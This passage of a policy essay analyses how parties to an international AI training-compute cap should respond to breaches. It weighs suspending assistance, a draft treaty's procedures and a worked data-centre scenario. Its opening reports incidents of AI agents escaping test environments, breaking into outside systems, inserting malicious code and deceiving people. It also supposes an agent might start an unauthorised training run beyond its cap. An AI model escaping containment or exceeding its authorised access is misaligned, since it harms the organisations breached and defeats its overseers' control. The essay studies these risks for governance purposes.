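The last type of breach has no counterpart in the older treaties. During a test in the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from its isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had broken into real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) says that a set-up mistake had left Anthropic's supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU's technology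 chief, Henna Virkkunen, later pointed to AI agents that had escaped their environments, inserted malicious code and deceived people.

These incidents show that a leading developer can fail to control its own systems. A similar failure could lead to a breach of a training cap. An agent with access to a large cluster might start a training run to complete its task, or continue one past the approved limit, without anyone at the company asking it to. The government might learn of the breach only after the company did.

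These incidents are not evidence about whether states would comply with a cap. The agents entered outside computers, which would not in itself break a limit on training, and no treaty on the subject existed. Nothing in these accounts suggests that a government ordered or approved the intrusions. The incidents came to light in companies' tests of their models' abilities, so they don't show how often such intrusions happen elsewhere.

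Managerial theory fits a first breach of this kind, since it comes from a lack of control and no government chose it. The developer may still be at fault. Accidentally connecting a test environment to the internet is an ordinary human error, and the threat of a fine could make companies check more carefully. A government's excuse also gets weaker with time, because after the incidents of 2026 governments know that agents can escape. If a party to a cap required no safeguards and an agent then broke the limit, the other parties could reasonably say that that party had tolerated the risk.

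Concealment would be the best evidence here as well. The developer should stop the system, preserve its records and tell the regulator, and the government should pass the report on at once. The other parties could then help find out how the system got past its controls. They should penalize a state only if it hid the incident or did nothing to prevent another one, because a state that expected a penalty for every accident would have a reason to hide them.

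### The enforcement case

An enforcement theorist could accept all this and still argue that the most important breaches would be deliberate. A cap well below current practice would be deep. Scher and colleagues describe DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B as near the frontier in 2025. DeepSeek-R1 used about four times the FLOP that their proposed cap would allow, and gpt-oss-120B used about five times as much as the cap.

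The gain from cheating could also be strategic. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. With a lead that short, one secret training run might change which country is ahead, and losing subsidised computing time would matter little by comparison. The two leading states also have large intelligence services, skilled engineers and money. The governments that understated the size of their warships under the Washington Naval Treaty were also capable.

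Managerial theorists would reply that private companies do much of the training, so even the leading states would have to regulate them. These states' regulators are small and would have trouble hiring. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers who work on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

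A low cap makes this reply stronger. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in twelve days would take 100,000 of the chips in the earlier example, while reaching 10²⁴ would take 1,000, which would fit in a modest data centre. A lower cap gives governments more reason to cheat, but it also means that more companies could cheat without their government's knowledge.

The reply does not excuse a leading state for long. Kessler's budget request would raise annual spending on enforcement by $179 million, about 7 per cent of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case. A government that can afford an inspectorate but leaves it too small year after year has chosen to lack capacity. Such a government also could not plausibly overlook a project with 100,000 chips and the power supply of a small city. Lack of capacity is a good explanation for small, scattered breaches in the first years of an agreement, but a poor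 one for breaches that are large or that continue after a warning.

### Which states are likely to commit which breaches

Enforcement theory best explains breaches that a government orders or protects, while managerial theory best explains evasion, honest disputes and a first accident with an AI system. The mix of breaches would differ from state to state.

With the United States and China, the other parties should worry most about secret projects and companies the government protects. If either government claims it was unable to comply, the other parties should consider that claim only once and ask what the government will spend to correct the problem. Private developers would still commit smaller breaches in both countries, and a quick public investigation would be good evidence that the government had not approved them.

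Wealthy states without a leading developer have less to gain from a secret training run. The European record suggests that their most common failures would be passing laws late and leaving offices unfilled. A deadline, with a modest penalty for missing it, would suit them better than technical help, since most can pay for their own inspectors.

States that host data centres or trade in chips but have few regulators are the most likely to breach involuntarily, and they have the strongest claim to help. But weak administration can also attract foreign developers, just as lax rules attract shipowners to register their vessels in certain countries. A developer might offer such a state jobs and investment in return for light scrutiny. If the government accepted and turned inspectors away, the breach would be deliberate, even though the state also lacked capacity.

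## What suspending assistance would do under an AI agreement

Suspending compliance assistance would most hurt states that host data centres but have few regulators, because they would rely on it most. However, the most detailed draft of an AI agreement provides for almost no such assistance to them.

### How the draft agreement treats a breach

Scher and colleagues drafted a proposed treaty of fifteen articles. It would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for any run above 10²². Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Each party would give the treaty's technical body a register of these clusters within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days.

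A party that suspects a breach first notifies the state concerned, which has 36 hours to acknowledge this and five days to explain itself. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the treaty's Executive Council can order a challenge inspection, and the state must admit inspectors within 24 hours. If the council finds a breach, it can demand more monitoring, restrict the state's AI activities, make it give up hardware or call for sanctions. It can also recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. Parties should normally try trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council first, but they may skip these steps when time is short.

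The government's reasons for the breach have no formal role in this procedure. Under Article II, unauthorised development above the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The assumption covers a company that miscounted its FLOP as well as a secret state project. It means the parties don't have to argue about motives when they may have only days to act. But it is a poor guide to what they should do afterwards, because it does not distinguish a government that lacked inspectors from one that told its inspectors to ignore the breach.

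None of the fifteen articles guarantees compliance assistance. Each party must find its own chip clusters and set up its own agency to police banned research. Foreign inspectors would accompany domestic officials on some inspections, but their job would be to check the work. An appendix adds only that a country may enlist "external assistance" in its search for chips. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, let members make voluntary contributions to each other's capacity-building. Donors could have stopped these at any time, so a state could have lost its help without a formal suspension.

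The main general benefit in the draft is the right to own and buy AI chips. Sales between parties have a presumption of approval, while sales to outsiders have a presumption of denial, and Scher and colleagues describe this as an incentive to join. When the council makes a state give up hardware, it therefore withdraws a general benefit much larger than free computing time.

The council could hardly use this power against the states with the most chips. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it would decide by consensus, so each could block a finding against itself. The penalties would therefore fall mainly on other states. In the earlier version, a council of fifteen decided most matters by majority and could have outvoted either country.

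### What other proposals would share

Other writers have proposed benefits that would be easier to suspend. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) describes an international laboratory for advanced AI that would distribute the gains from its research among participating states. Because a state would receive its share as a participant, a rule suspending the share after a breach would be simple to add. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them to groups that AI developers neglect, but suspending this benefit would hurt the people the organisation was meant to help.

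Whether a suspension is fair depends partly on why the parties share benefits. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) mentions two reasons. One is that everybody bears some of the risk from AI and so should receive some of the gains. The other is that many agreements are deals. The Nagoya Protocol on genetic resources, for example, can crudely be seen as an exchange of benefits for access to those resources. If a state receives free computing time in exchange for observing a cap, it has no claim to that time once it breaks the cap. The claim is harder to cancel if the computing time is compensation for risk, because the state's people still bear the risk from every other country's AI. Parties that want to be able to suspend a benefit should therefore state in the treaty that it is given in exchange for compliance.

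Scholefield and colleagues recommend letting a network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, pause a model's development if the risk is unacceptable. A pause applies to the model instead of the state and works the same way whatever caused the breach, so the institutes could order one before anyone had investigated the government's intentions.

The rules on withdrawal also limit how long a suspension can usefully last. Finke recommends allowing withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. A state facing a year without benefits might prefer to withdraw and be free of the cap after four months, although other parties could dispute its reasons. Scher and colleagues would require twelve months' notice and make the departing state hand over or disable its covered chip clusters. Under those terms, even a state under a long suspension would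 usually be better off staying.

### Which benefits to suspend

A treaty could offer more assistance than Scher and colleagues' draft does and still allow penalties, but the parties would first have to sort the benefits by what happens when a state loses them.

| Benefit | Effect of its loss on the government | Effect of its loss on compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Research computing and access to advanced models | Complaints from universities and companies | Very little |
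| Chip registry, inspector training and tools for evaluating models | Little political cost | The regulator finds fewer breaches |
| Monitoring equipment | Possibly none, and a cheat would welcome it | Other parties can no longer see what the chips are doing |

The obvious policy is to suspend research computing and model access after a deliberate breach and keep everything else in place.

Suspending access to computing power is easiest when the chips are abroad. A provider can close a university's account in a day, but taking back chips already installed in the country requires the government's cooperation or some means of disabling them remotely. Suspending access to a restricted model hurts a country only to the extent that the model is better than those freely available. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and they expect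 the developers of many of these to have published the weights, the numbers that make up a finished model. Once people have copied a published model, nobody can take it back from them. The parties would also do well to exempt hospitals that already use a model to treat patients.

Suspending the registry as a penalty for a first breach could cause a second. If the foreign technicians who run it leave for four months, at least one 90-day deadline for updating the chip register will fall while they are away, and the state may miss it without their help.

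Monitoring equipment needs its own category because it serves the other parties. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that domestic regulators and treaty verifiers need very different things from hardware controls. A regulator may accept a company's own records if it can punish the company for false ones. Treaty inspectors need evidence that holds up even if the government is lying, such as pictures from tamper-proof cameras, so removing the cameras would penalise the inspectors. Scher and colleagues' draft sensibly requires owners to switch off their chips if the technical body cannot verify what the chips are doing.

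The state may not accept this division. A government that has lost its computing time could retaliate by expelling the foreign trainers or unplugging the cameras. The treaty should make that a separate and more serious breach, and the rule about switching off unverified chips would give the parties an immediate response. Without that rule, a state could use monitoring as a bargaining chip, and the other parties might restore its benefits just to get the cameras back.

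### Inspectors who learn to build AI

Training for regulators can also teach skills used in AI development. An official who learns to estimate the FLOP in a training run also learns something about how to plan one, and may later move to a national laboratory. Continuing this assistance after a deliberate breach could then help the violator.

How much a course would help someone build a model depends on what it teaches. Matching customs records to a chip registry would not help, but reading training code would help somewhat, and Scher and colleagues' draft requires somebody to read that code before approving any run above 10²² FLOP. Even so, a short course would not produce a frontier developer. Scher and colleagues cite the head of an Amazon research laboratory, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model.

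The parties can reduce the risk by dividing the inspection work. Local inspectors would find chips, check electricity use and visit buildings, while a visiting team examined the code. After a deliberate breach, the parties could stop courses on training methods and continue the others. The state would then depend on foreigners for the most technical work, which it may resent, but its inspectors could still find an illegal site.

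### States with their own AI industry

Suspending assistance would have little effect on the two leading states, the United States and China. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the members of the Executive Council pay for the regular budget, so both states would be donors. They would probably also supply much of the shared computing power, so losing access to it would not hurt them.

Both would miss the chip trade more. According to Scher and colleagues, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. A treaty right to buy chips would be especially valuable to China, whose purchases the United States now restricts, so China would have more to lose if the right were suspended. But the loss would take effect slowly, because a state keeps the chips it already has, which remain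 useful for a few years, and China is developing its own suppliers. A government that expects to gain a decisive lead within months may not worry about a chip shortage three years later.

Finke expects the parties to raise the cap in steps as AI becomes safer to develop. They could also agree to withhold the next increase from a state that had broken the current cap, although Finke does not propose this. The penalty would most hurt states with large AI industries, where it is most needed, because they have more use for a higher cap. It would depend on close monitoring, since a state that had secretly trained above one cap could do the same under the next.

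Partial suspension can at best supplement other penalties against the leading states. It is suited to penalizing countries that want foreign computing power and have no frontier developer.

### Days to train a model, months to train an inspector

Help may come too late to matter. Scher and colleagues calculate how long clusters of different sizes would need to reach their cap of 10²⁴ FLOP:

| H100 chips | Time to reach the cap |
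|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 days |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | 11.7 days |
| 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | 2 years |

Training an inspector takes months. Even the draft's procedure, which is fast for a treaty, is slow compared with how quickly a large cluster can exceed the cap on computation. If the state takes all five days to explain itself and the council then orders an inspection at once, the inspectors could arrive on the sixth day. By then a cluster of 1,000 chips would have done half the computation the cap allows, and a cluster of 10,000 would have done five times the allowed amount.

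The technology also changes while inspectors are learning. Scher and colleagues cite research showing that the computation needed for a given level of ability has fallen each year to about a third of the previous year's level. If that continued, inspectors who spent a year learning to find sites with 1,000 chips would start work when about 330 chips could do the same job. The draft's restrictions on research are meant to slow this trend.

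Suspension has the same weakness, however, because losing computing time next month does not stop a training run that ends this week. The threat of suspension can deter a government from starting a run, but once a run has begun, only a halt is fast enough. Scher and colleagues' draft already requires a party that discovers a run above the limits to report it and stop it. If the treaty makes the halt immediate and unconditional, the parties have time to find out what happened before choosing between help and a penalty.

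Most of the help has to arrive even earlier. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, long enough for visiting experts to set up monitoring before the chips start running. Smaller clusters in existing buildings give less warning, but the draft's requirement of 14 days' notice before any transfer of AI chips would give a regulator time to ask who the buyer is and where the chips are going.

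### An unregistered data centre

Suppose a middle-income state has thirty inspectors, and the treaty's technical body pays twenty of them. The state's universities receive free computing time worth $10 million a year. A company in the state installs 1,000 H100s without registering them and starts a training run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the cap. On the fourth day, a technician reports the project to another party to the treaty. Nobody outside the country knows whether the government was involved.

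The parties could suspend everything at once, or they could use a response ladder that begins with a halt.

| Day | Computation if the run continues | Immediate full suspension | Response ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP | All benefits and assistance stop | The parties demand a halt within 24 hours |
| 5 | 4.3 × 10²³ | The run continues | The state cuts the mill's power and seals it |
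| 12 | 10²⁴ | The model passes the cap | Investigators examine records and interview officials |
| 19 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | The run continues | The investigators report their diagnosis |
| 24 | 2 × 10²⁴ | The company has its model | The parties have suspended some benefits |

The table understates the case for full suspension in one respect. Losing everything might shock the government into sending its police to the mill the same day, and suspension wouldn't stop them because no foreign donor pays them. The parties could also demand a halt and suspend everything at the same time. If the power goes off on day 5 either way, the two responses differ only in what happens afterward.

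After a full suspension, twenty of the thirty inspectors lose their pay. All thirty could visit every large industrial building in the country once a month, but the remaining ten need three months. If another company starts a similar run at a random time in one of those buildings, the chance that an inspector arrives before the model passes the cap is now 13 per cent, down from 39 per cent.

Under the ladder, the investigators have two weeks, from day 5 to day 19, to find out who knew about the mill. If the government refuses to halt the run or obstructs the investigation, the parties treat the breach as deliberate and immediately suspend the government's general benefits. Refusing to halt would also justify harsher measures, because the run would still be going.

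Suppose the government cooperates, and the investigators find that it tolerated this breach but could not have found others like it. Three months earlier, an inspector had noticed that 1,000 chips in the customs records were missing from the registry, and had asked to visit the mill. A deputy minister refused because the company had promised to build a technology campus. The investigators also find forty other shipments that nobody had tried to match, because the registry and the customs service use different product codes.

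The parties therefore suspend the universities' computing time for six months. They keep paying the inspectors directly and send two specialists to connect the databases. The suspension can end early if the state lets inspectors enter buildings without a minister's permission and brings a case against the company, neither of which requires the computing time.

An enforcement theorist would object that the penalty is too small. Six months of computing time is worth $5 million, and the campus may have been worth more to the deputy minister. The larger penalty should fall on the company. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so giving up 1,000 of them would cost the company roughly $31 million and leave it with nothing to train on. The deputy minister would also have no campus. If the state misses its next register deadline despite the help, the parties can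 extend the suspension and block its purchases of new chips.

The ladder works in this case because the technician spoke up in time. If the mill had held 10,000 chips, the company would have passed the cap on the second day and finished the model on the third. The parties would then have had to demand that the state seize every copy of the model, and one might already have been abroad, where neither a suspension nor a ladder could recover it. The best chance of preventing that breach was three months earlier, when the inspector asked to visit the mill.
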